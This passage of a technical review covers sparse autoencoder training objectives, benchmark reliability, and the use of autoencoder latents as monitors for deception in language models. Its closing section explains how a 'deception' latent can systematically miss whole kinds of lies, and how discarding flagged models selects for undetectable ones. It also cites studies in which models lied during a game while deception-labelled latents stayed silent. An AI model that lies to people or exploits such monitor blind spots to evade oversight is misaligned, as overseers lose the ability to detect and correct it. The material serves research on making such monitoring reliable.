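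| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

Variance explained falls by less than one percentage point, a smaller drop than for Matryoshka SAEs, which had even less absorption. A change in L0 cannot explain the gains, because both designs had the same L0.

Some of the scores are much weaker evidence than others. The overlap score measures almost exactly what training penalised. The meta-SAE composition score and the paper's clustering score, which links latents with similar columns, should both improve once training has pushed the columns apart, whether or not the latents have become simpler concepts.

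Absorption is a better test, although SAEBench's score for it also depends on the decoder columns. The penalty should also do little to reduce absorption like that of "short", whose latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. Squared, that is 0.014. In a dictionary whose latents typically overlap with their nearest neighbour by 0.11, the general "starts with S" latent may not be the nearest neighbour of the "short" latent. Spurious correlation removal is less directly tied to the penalty, and it improved slightly for Gemma and more for Llama. OrtSAE did no better than BatchTopK at sparse probing, where fewer gaps should have helped.

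OrtSAE's penalty may force apart features that belong together, because it applies to siblings such as "poodle" and "terrier" as well as to parents and children. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that parents and children tend to have perpendicular directions in language models, while siblings often overlap. It therefore proposes a weaker condition, "conditional orthogonality", that requires perpendicular directions only between levels of a hierarchy.

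The damage is probably modest when features overlap weakly. If two true features have a similarity of 0.3 and training makes their columns perpendicular, each column turns by only about 9° and keeps a similarity of 0.99 with its feature. At a true similarity of 0.6, each column turns by about 18° and the similarity falls to 0.95. OrtSAE's penalty is only one term in the loss, so columns can still overlap if the data strongly support it.

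*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies a broader penalty to the squared overlap of every pair of columns. The total penalty cannot reach zero when there are more latents than dimensions. With 65,536 latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.02.

Either penalty also undermines the overlap measure that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to choose L0, because a low value may reflect the penalty rather than a good choice of L0. Anyone using OrtSAE would do better to choose L0 on an ordinary SAE first.

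### C²R

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, attribute both splitting and absorption to losses that are computed separately for each input. When the "dog" latent does not fire on a poodle, such a loss does not take into account that the latent fired on a terrier elsewhere in the batch. To fix this, they propose cross-sample consistency regularisation, which measures each latent across the whole batch.

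Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent *i*'s activations on a batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder column is most similar to its own. The added term is

$$\frac{\lambda_C}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, or zero if it is negative.

The Euclidean length of a list of activations grows more slowly than its sum, so the penalty rises when two latents share the same inputs. A latent that fires at 1 on 100 inputs has a list of length 10. If two latents divide those inputs equally, each list has length 7.1, for a total of 14.1. An L1 penalty is 100 in both cases. The factor $\rho_i^2$ limits the penalty to latents that write similar directions, so that unrelated concepts don't merge.

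The effect on absorption is less straightforward. Take a batch with 20 dogs of other breeds and 5 poodles, all features at strength 1 and decoder columns of length one. The "poodle" latent takes over a share α of the "dog" direction:

| Share absorbed, α | L1 penalty | Sum of list lengths | Gate, ρ² | Gate × sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
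| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 0.50 | 3.82 |

The sum of lengths does penalise full absorption, unlike L1. But it is lowest at α = 1/3, so by itself it would favour some absorption. In general, the lowest point is at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where *A* is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child and *B* is the sum of the child's squared strengths. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio *A*/*B* of about 82 in Gemma-2-2B, which puts the lowest point at about 0.10. A "dog" latent that fires at 90% of its usual level on poodles would do little harm. In 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined, absorption was above the lowest point, where the sum of lengths pushes it down. Their theoretical guarantee against absorption is therefore conditional, as they say, and doesn't extend to removing it entirely.

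With the gate included, the faithful dictionary has the lowest penalty. But between α = 0 and α = 1, the sum of lengths changes by only 5%, while the gate rises from 0 to 0.5. Nearly all the pressure against absorption in this example therefore comes from penalizing decoder overlap, as in OrtSAE, but with more weight on latents that fire often or strongly.

An ablation gives the consistency idea some support. Without the gate, absorption was 0.052, compared with 0.059 for the full method and 0.199 for BatchTopK. However, removing the gate also made the language model's predictions from the reconstructions much worse, so the low absorption could have other causes.

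The main tests used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives absorption at *k* = 100 for these SAEs and for SAEs trained on other models and data. Each figure comes from a single run, except for the averages in the first row.

| Setting | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, five runs | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Same layer, one billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
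| Same layer, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Both methods clearly beat BatchTopK on Gemma, but the difference between them is less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals for absorption overlap in the five-run test (0.082 ± 0.020 and 0.066 ± 0.019), but C²R was ahead in every row, so it probably has a small advantage. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than either in the same test (0.036), though predictions from their reconstructions were slightly worse.

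Absorption also fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the penalty, from 0.193 at $\lambda_C$ = 0.1 to 0.043 at 10. Because *k* was fixed, this is good evidence that the penalty causes the reduction. The researchers chose $\lambda_C$ = 5, the highest value that did not harm the predictions.

The evidence that C²R reduces splitting is weak, although that was half its purpose. BatchTopK needed an average of 1.10 latents per letter and C²R needed 1.04, with overlapping confidence intervals. There was little splitting to remove, so first letters are a poor test of whether the method reduces it. C²R scored 0.10 on composition and BatchTopK scored 0.33. But this score is the average overlap between each decoder column and its nearest neighbour, which C²R's gate penalises directly.

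Concept-removal tests depend less on the training objective. C²R scored 0.105 on spurious correlation removal, compared with 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for BatchTopK. C²R also outperformed both on targeted probe perturbation.

Jin and colleagues found that 0.06% of latents were dead in BatchTopK, 0.9% in C²R and 4.6% in OrtSAE. They suggest that OrtSAE's uniform penalty disrupts rare latents before they have stabilized, while C²R penalizes latents that seldom fire less strongly. That weaker penalty could also leave rare families less protected from absorption. In a batch of 2,048 tokens, a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens appears about 2% of the time, and its list has length zero in every other batch. The researchers found no more absorption for rare letters than for common ones, but they tested this on an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the result doesn't show what C²R does for rare concepts.

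They also acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. The sibling problem therefore applies here too.

### Tree SAE and other built-in hierarchies

A penalty discourages a silent parent, while an explicit tree can forbid one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in layers and assign latents in the later layers to parents in earlier ones. A gate then turns off any child whose parent is silent:

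$$f_i^{*} = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f^{*}_{\text{parent}(i)} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Latents without a parent attach to an imaginary root that is always on. If "poodle" is a child of "dog", "poodle" cannot fire while "dog" is at zero, so it cannot fully absorb "dog".

The loss is the Matryoshka loss, with each layer of the tree adding the next group of latents. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one parent and one child, this loss avoids solutions in which the parent's direction is unrelated to the child's concept.

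The tree changes during training. Every 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the trainer adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires, and gives dead children to the parents with the most loss per child. If three parents had losses of 90, 60 and 30 and there were six children to assign, the parents would get three, two and one. Halfway through training, any child that is still dead moves to the root, where no parent restricts when it fires.

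Cao and colleagues tested dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0s from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they explained more variance than either. The researchers matched the sparsity of each tree layer to the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE, so L0 doesn't explain the similarity. Matryoshka SAEs use nearly the same loss without the gate, so their similar scores suggest that the nested loss causes most of the reduction in absorption.

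The gate is more clearly useful for recording which latents are related. Earlier work usually called one latent the parent of another if it fired nearly every time the other did. Cao and colleagues show that this test is too easy to pass. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a latent for party names such as "Republican", because it fired weakly on the same tokens. Latents that fire on a fifth of all tokens pass the test as parents of almost any other latent.

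They therefore add a requirement about direction. They train a probe to detect when the child fires, and the parent's and child's decoder columns must both be among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs produced far more pairs that met both requirements than the other designs. But the gate guarantees the first requirement for every assigned pair and the loss encourages the second, so this score largely measures what Tree SAEs are trained to do. Even so, some assigned pairs did not meet both requirements.

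The tree doesn't depend on forcing related features apart. Measurements suggest that parents and children hardly overlap: among pairs in which the parent always fired with the child, the average overlap was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. This supports penalties between levels, although selecting pairs this way excludes fully absorbed ones.

With the gate, a reviewer monitoring a model can no longer cover cases that a general "deception" latent misses by adding one of its children to the alarm, because the child is zero whenever its parent is. The gate also doesn't prevent partial absorption, since it requires only that the parent be above zero. The tree can't represent a child that sometimes appears without its parent.

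The main drawback of the tree structure is dead latents. Without reallocation, 8% of the latents in one layer of a four-layer tree stayed dead. Reallocation combined with an auxiliary loss on every layer reduced this to nearly zero. But the main experiments applied the auxiliary loss only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues list dead latents as a limitation and suggest a softer gate.

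*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a two-level design whose top level must also reconstruct the activation alone. It adds a "bi-orthogonality" penalty, which pushes each top-level latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder columns. The paper reports that this greatly reduced dead latents. It should not be expected to prevent absorption. In the family of dictionaries from the absorption proof, the "dog" encoder and the "poodle" decoder satisfy

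$$(v_1-\delta v_2)\cdot(v_2+\delta v_1)=\delta-\delta=0$$

for every δ, and the "poodle" encoder is perpendicular to the "dog" decoder as well. The fully absorbing dictionary therefore pays no more than the faithful one.

### Matching pursuit

The designs so far score all latents at once. Costa and colleagues replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one after another:

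1. Set the remainder *r* equal to the activation *x*.
2. Find the latent whose decoder column $d_i$, of length one, has the largest product $d_i \cdot r$.
3. Add that product to the latent's activation, and subtract $(d_i \cdot r)\,d_i$ from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the allowed number of steps runs out.

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the column just chosen, so the next latent has to explain something else. Costa and colleagues expect this to suit hierarchies, where a parent would explain the general part of an activation and a child the rest. Siblings can overlap freely because the algorithm doesn't restrict the dictionary as a whole.

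They tested the idea on artificial data with 20 concepts. Three of the 11 parent concepts had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features lacked. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless siblings were very similar. The scores compare decoder directions with the true ones, so they test direction fairly but don't show whether each latent fires whenever it should.

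Choosing latents in sequence does not rule out absorption. With the faithful dictionary, encoding a poodle takes two steps, one for "dog" and one for "poodle". If the "poodle" latent writes both directions, its dot product with the activation is 1.41, against 1 for the "dog" latent. The algorithm therefore picks the "poodle" latent first, which leaves no residual, and the "dog" latent does not fire. The absorbing dictionary saves a step, which helps whenever the number of steps is limited.

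This may explain why the method did badly on GPT-2. Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the designs they tested, but they also had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and their decoder columns overlapped more. The comparison does not match L0 exactly, since they capped the number of latents for matching pursuit and let the average vary. Still, the results fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the method can reconstruct synthetic data well without learning its features.

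Measured overlap also depends on which latents are compared. In vision models, Costa and colleagues found more overlap across the whole matching pursuit dictionary than in ordinary SAEs, but less among the latents active together on an input. An overlap score computed from the whole decoder would count against a design that deliberately allows siblings to overlap.

Matching pursuit also lets an analyst allow more steps after training without making the reconstruction worse, while a TopK SAE may degrade if *k* changes. In CLIP, a model that represents both images and text, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for the two, while matching pursuit found more latents that responded to both. Matching pursuit is slower, because each step depends on the one before and requires a new comparison with the whole dictionary. Costa and colleagues present the design as a way to study hierarchical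 features, and do not claim that it is better overall.

### The objectives compared

The table compares each objective with an ordinary SAE, usually TopK or BatchTopK. It also includes Matryoshka SAEs for reference. An asterisk marks a composition result that is based only on the decoder columns.

| Objective | Absorption | Splitting | Hedging | Composition | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
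| Tied weights | Reduced in toy models | Untested | Not prevented | Untested | Untested |
| OrtSAE | Reduced | No clear change | Untested | Reduced* | Worsened |
| C²R | Reduced | No clear change | Untested | Reduced* | Slightly worsened |
| Tree SAE | Reduced | Reduced | Untested | Reduced* | Worsened |
| Two-level SAE with bi-orthogonality | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Reduced |
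| Matching pursuit | Reduced in a toy model, worsened in GPT-2 | Worsened in GPT-2 | Untested | Worsened* | Untested |
| Matryoshka | Reduced | Reduced | Worsened | Reduced* | Worsened at low L0 |

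## Telling whether a new objective has helped

A researcher who changes a training objective wants to know whether the new latents match the model's features better than the old ones did. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, so papers compare proxy scores that should rise as the match improves, such as sparse probing and the concept-removal tests. Most of these scores come from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built because better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. But these scores are still proxies, and many of the reported gains are small.

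### Noise in a single score

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, David Chanin audited six of SAEBench's evaluations. He first ran each one five times on the same dictionary, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the evaluation's random seed changed, so any spread in the results is noise.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
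|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates each of two dictionaries once. If one run has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin used a wider margin than the usual 1.96 standard deviations:

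$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

One example is sae-probes, a version of *k*-sparse probing that averages over 113 classification tasks. With *k* = 5, the dictionary in the table scores 0.800, and a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for the same layer scores 0.806. The gap of 0.006 is less than the smallest reliable difference, which is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. One run on each dictionary is therefore not enough to conclude that the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary is better.

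Repeating the evaluation five times per dictionary lowers the threshold to about 1.5*s* by Chanin's formula, or 0.003 here. (His text gives 1.0*s*, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Both scores above are averages over five runs, so the smaller dictionary probably does score slightly higher. But that result applies only to these two dictionaries. A claim about an objective also has to allow for how much retraining each dictionary from a new seed would change the score, which can't be measured by repeating the evaluation on the same dictionaries.

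Other scores are much noisier. When targeted probe perturbation silences only ten latents, the threshold is about 0.04, more than the dictionary's score of 0.025. OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 in spurious correlation removal on Gemma is also below the threshold in the table. That threshold is only a rough guide for other dictionaries, since the noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four Chanin tested.

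### Two scores that can fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. The four were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of *k* = 50 and *k* = 100. Reconstruction, probing and automated interpretability all improved as training went on.

Scores on the two concept-removal tests often fell during training. Targeted probe perturbation fell in all four dictionaries when it silenced 50 or more latents. Spurious correlation removal fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries even at ten latents, its standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone who trusted these scores would conclude that training had damaged the dictionary.

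Longer training could make a concept harder to remove, because the loss favours absorption. To check, Chanin built versions of the tests for artificial data, where he knew the true features and could measure how well each dictionary had recovered them. He also built a perfect dictionary from those features. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect one, so the test is flawed.

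Across the trained dictionaries, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and true recovery was 0.65 when the test silenced ten latents and −0.64 when it silenced 500. With ten latents, the correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the artificial data. Targeted probe perturbation with ten latents had a correlation with true recovery close to zero. Chanin advises against using either test.

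This removes some of the support for Matryoshka SAEs, OrtSAE and C²R, all of which did well on these tests. It may also explain why the two tests disagreed when Chanin and his colleagues tuned the weights of nested dictionaries.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 for probes that used 16 latents to detect features the dictionaries could be expected to cover. However, its scores saturate easily. On single-feature tasks, almost every dictionary scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across dictionaries.

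### Close variants

Someone tuning an objective usually compares dictionaries that differ in one setting. Chanin imitated this with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which drew one, two, three or four nested sizes at random at each training step. He trained each variant from three seeds and evaluated every dictionary at nine points during training. For each score, he then calculated how much of the variance came from the choice of variant:

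$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{time}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{time}}$ is the variance over a single run. Pure noise produces a share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as his threshold.

Only seven of 34 scores passed. Four were basic statistics: squared error, variance explained, the similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that are alive. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine scores, including both concept-removal tests at ten latents, the best variant was different for each seed, so a paper that ran each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed.

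The four variants may be about equally good, in which case an accurate score should not separate them. Three seeds are also few for this kind of calculation. Still, the scores agreed with one another much better when the dictionaries were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the longer runs, compared with 0.08 for the close variants.

### Absorption was outside the audit

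Chanin left SAEBench's absorption and composition scores out of his audit because each diagnoses one fault rather than measuring general quality. The audit is therefore no evidence for or against the reductions in absorption that papers report for nested training, overlap penalties and C²R.

In the five-run test of C²R, absorption was lower than with BatchTopK by several times the margin of error, so noise is not the main concern. But SAEBench's absorption score can be consistent across runs and still count accidental overlap as absorption. Artificial data could show how often this happens, because we know exactly when each parent and child feature is present in them.

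### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, provides such data. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Siblings never appear together, and a child activates more strongly when its parent does. The most common features can appear on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active per input.

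The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of dictionaries trained on real models. The researchers trained five designs at L0s from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each. For designs with a sparsity penalty, software adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target, so every comparison was at matched L0.

They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between each latent and the true feature paired with it, and by the latent's F1 as a detector of the feature it most resembled. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, even though they explained relatively little variance. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes.

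Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor recovery. To find out why, the researchers kept the number of features fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forced the features to overlap more. The other designs then explained less variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more, while its recovery got worse. When directions overlap heavily, some unrelated latent nearly always fits a little of the remaining activation, so matching pursuit's low error came partly from fitting noise.

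The result for Matryoshka SAEs calls for more caution, because the benchmark may suit them unusually well. Their nested sizes were 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, and the first three equal the numbers of features in the top three levels of the benchmark's trees. Nobody could match the sizes to a real model's hierarchy in this way. But Matryoshka SAEs also came first on deeper trees with two children per parent, so the match is unlikely to fully explain the result.

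The ranking also depends on how researchers train and score the dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used their own settings to test four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. In the table, recovery is the average similarity between true features and the latents that best match them.

| Design | Variance explained, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 20 | Variance explained, *k* = 100 | Recovery, *k* = 100 |
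|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so the two papers conflict only over how Matryoshka SAEs compare with BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Neither paper explains the conflict. They used different recovery measures and L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave each nested size its own auxiliary loss, which helped, and it is unclear whether Korznikov and colleagues did the same.

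Korznikov and colleagues also made simpler data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, and used dictionaries with as many latents as features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The data contain no hierarchy, so this experiment can't show whether an objective prevents absorption, but it does show that a dictionary can reconstruct data well while recovering very few of the features.

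Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. An objective that fails on it, where every feature really is a direction, is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. They also had to guess how strong the correlations and hierarchies among features should be. When they made the features' strengths vary much more, plain L1 SAEs matched the true directions best. A new objective should therefore beat its baseline on several versions of the data.

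### Dictionaries with random parts

If a score measures what a dictionary has learned, it should fall sharply when part of the dictionary is random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of handicapped SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each column must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
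- A frozen encoder keeps random directions for detecting inputs, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
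| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Some of these gaps are very small. The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on RAVEL, and its latents were almost as easy for a language model to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs' lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, but in only 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the model's features.

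Half of each handicapped SAE still learned, so the comparison does not show that SAEs are no better than random ones. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and probing depends only on that. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder columns of a trained Gemma Scope SAE. Its sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, while its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

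A soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A column of length one that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves the decoder plenty of room to learn. The researchers partly answered this objection by raising the limit to 0.95, which leaves at most about 0.31 for a learned direction. The RAVEL score then fell only to 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent only to 0.637.

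Fully random dictionaries do much worse. When Chanin randomised a Gemma Scope SAE and set its threshold to keep the same L0, sparse probing fell from 0.858 to 0.744 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.291. A random control like this gives the actual baseline. Without it, someone who assumed that chance was 0.5 might think 0.744 was a respectable sparse probing score.

The same problem arises when evaluating SAEs on image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. One popular score hardly distinguished the three, and another ranked the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

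Korznikov and colleagues did not measure absorption, so nobody knows how a frozen dictionary would score on it. A low score could easily mislead, since a frozen encoder might show little absorption simply because it has no good "dog" latent.

### A minimum test

A convincing claim that a new objective fixes one of these failures needs at least five things:

1. Matched L0. The new objective and an ordinary SAE should have the same width, training data and L0, at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a range from 20 to 200.
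2. Several seeds. Each setting needs at least three training runs, and preferably five, and the gain has to exceed the variation between them.
3. Known features. The objective should recover more of the true features in artificial data with hierarchies and correlations, under more than one version of the data.
4. Random controls. The same scores should be much lower for a random dictionary with the same L0, and for dictionaries with frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reading each gap separately, without combining them into one verdict.
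5. All the failures together. The researchers should measure every failure in the same dictionaries, because a fix for one often worsens another.

Training with more seeds also shows which latents recur. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that, in three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 latents sampled from SAEs for image models carried over to all four other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that training failed. Latents that never learned anything would distort the count, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes those whose encoder row and decoder column have a similarity of 0.1 or less.

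For the fifth requirement, the measure of each failure should differ from what the new objective penalises. The table lists one suggested measure of each failure for artificial data and one for a language model.

| Failure | With known features | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Parent latent's recall on each of its children | Recall on each labelled subtype |
| Splitting | Number of latents needed to cover one feature | Rise in F1 as a probe gains latents |
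| Hedging | Amount of correlated features in a latent's encoder and decoder | False alarms on topics that often accompany the concept |
| Composition | Latents that fire only when two independent features coincide | The same, for labelled pairs such as colour and shape |
| Dead latents | Share that never fire | Share silent over a fixed number of tokens |

Every recall figure also needs the latent's precision beside it.

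The comparison takes a moderate amount of computing time. Chanin's shorter runs took about three hours each on one Nvidia H100 chip. Testing two objectives at four L0s with five seeds requires 40 runs, or about 120 hours. The same number of runs on SynthSAEBench would take 10 to 14 hours.

None of the objectives covered so far has passed the whole test. Matryoshka SAEs come closest, with results at matched L0, on known features and for most of the failures. But those results come from different papers and different dictionaries, and the two papers that used SynthSAEBench report conflicting results. For OrtSAE, C²R and Tree SAE, the most obvious gap is hedging, which their papers did not measure.

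## Relying on a latent to detect dangerous behaviour

Most safety arguments that rely on a latent rest on one of two claims. The first is that the latent fires when the model deceives. The second is that the model did not deceive because the latent did not fire, for example during a test or a month of use.

If a latent fires on every deception, then the model isn't deceiving when the latent doesn't fire. Establishing this requires high recall on every kind of deception the model might attempt. But the usual evidence is a set of passages on which the latent fired, most of them deceptive. Such passages support the converse, that the model is deceiving when the latent fires. They can't establish recall, because they leave out any deception the latent missed.

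The table shows the effect of each failure. It uses the first claim in the weaker form that this evidence supports. The literal form fails wherever the second claim fails.

| Failure | "If the latent fires, the model is deceiving" | "If it is silent, the model is not deceiving" |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Can still be true | False for any kind of deception that a more specific latent has taken over |
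| Splitting | Can still be true | False for the kinds that belong to other latents |
| Conflation | False when another concept that shares the latent sets it off | Can still be true, unless a concept mixed in negatively keeps the latent off |
| Dead latent | Untestable, since the latent never fires | Empty, since the latent is silent whatever the model does |

A dictionary may have no live latent for a rare kind of deception, as is common for rare concepts. If so, when its other latents are inactive, that is no evidence about whether the deception is occurring.

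### An invented example with ten kinds of deception

Suppose a company tests its "deception" latent on 1,000 deceptive answers, 100 of each of ten kinds. One kind, false claims about test results, has its own latent, which fully absorbs the "deception" direction. The "deception" latent fires on all 900 answers of the other nine kinds but on none of the 100 false claims about test results. Its recall is 90% overall but zero for that kind.

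Reading the latent's strongest activations would not reveal this, even with 200 examples instead of 20, because the missed answers all have an activation of zero and sit at the bottom of a sorted list with the honest answers. Automatic labels have a similar weakness. In the standard procedure, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it, a language model reads passages from several levels of activation, plus some random passages on which the latent didn't fire, and these random passages will seldom include a false claim about a test result. Chanin and colleagues note that most work on latents studies the strongest activations, and that several more rigorous studies measured only precision.

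A random sample of deceptive answers is more revealing. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that the latent misses. But someone has to find and label those answers without using the latent, and one or two misses in 20 could easily be mistaken for noise.

The latent's misses are systematic, because whether it fires depends on the kind of deception. If it missed a random 10% of deceptions, a model that deceived five times would go undetected with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the latent misses false claims about test results, so a model that makes five of them always goes undetected. If the company discards versions of its model that set off the alarm, the versions it keeps are more likely to be those whose lies the latent misses.

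The same kind of calculation shows how much we learn when the latent does not fire. Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers are deceptive, split equally among the ten kinds, and the latent also fires on 1% of honest answers. It then does not fire on 100 deceptive answers and 98,010 honest ones, so the chance of deception when it does not fire is about 0.1%, down from 1%, which is useful. But if the model is reporting test results and could only be deceiving about those, the chance is still about 1%, because the latent misses that kind of deception.

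### Latents labelled "deception" when models lie

Latents that respond to deception under controlled conditions are easy to find. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports "deception-associated features", including a latent in a late layer that fires strongly under instructions to deceive but not under instructions to be truthful. The method selects the two latents in each layer that differ most between the two conditions. Because the prompts in those conditions are worded differently, a selected latent may detect the instruction to lie, and so could fail to fire when a model lies without being told to.

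*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie without being told to. Each model played the secret leader of a faction in a game, at the point when the other players demand to know which side it is on. Lying is the easiest way to win, and all 38 models lied at least once. When the researchers examined Gemma Scope latents during the lies, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of them. Of the latents the researchers expected to activate, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

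Anyone who had taken those inactive latents as evidence that the model was honest would have been wrong. But the samples were small, and the result doesn't show why the latents stayed inactive. They may detect text *about* deception, such as stories of betrayal, in which case they worked properly and only their labels were misleading. Absorption or splitting would produce the same result. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to look for other latents that supplied a "deception" direction while the model was lying.

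### Detectors built from latents against plain probes

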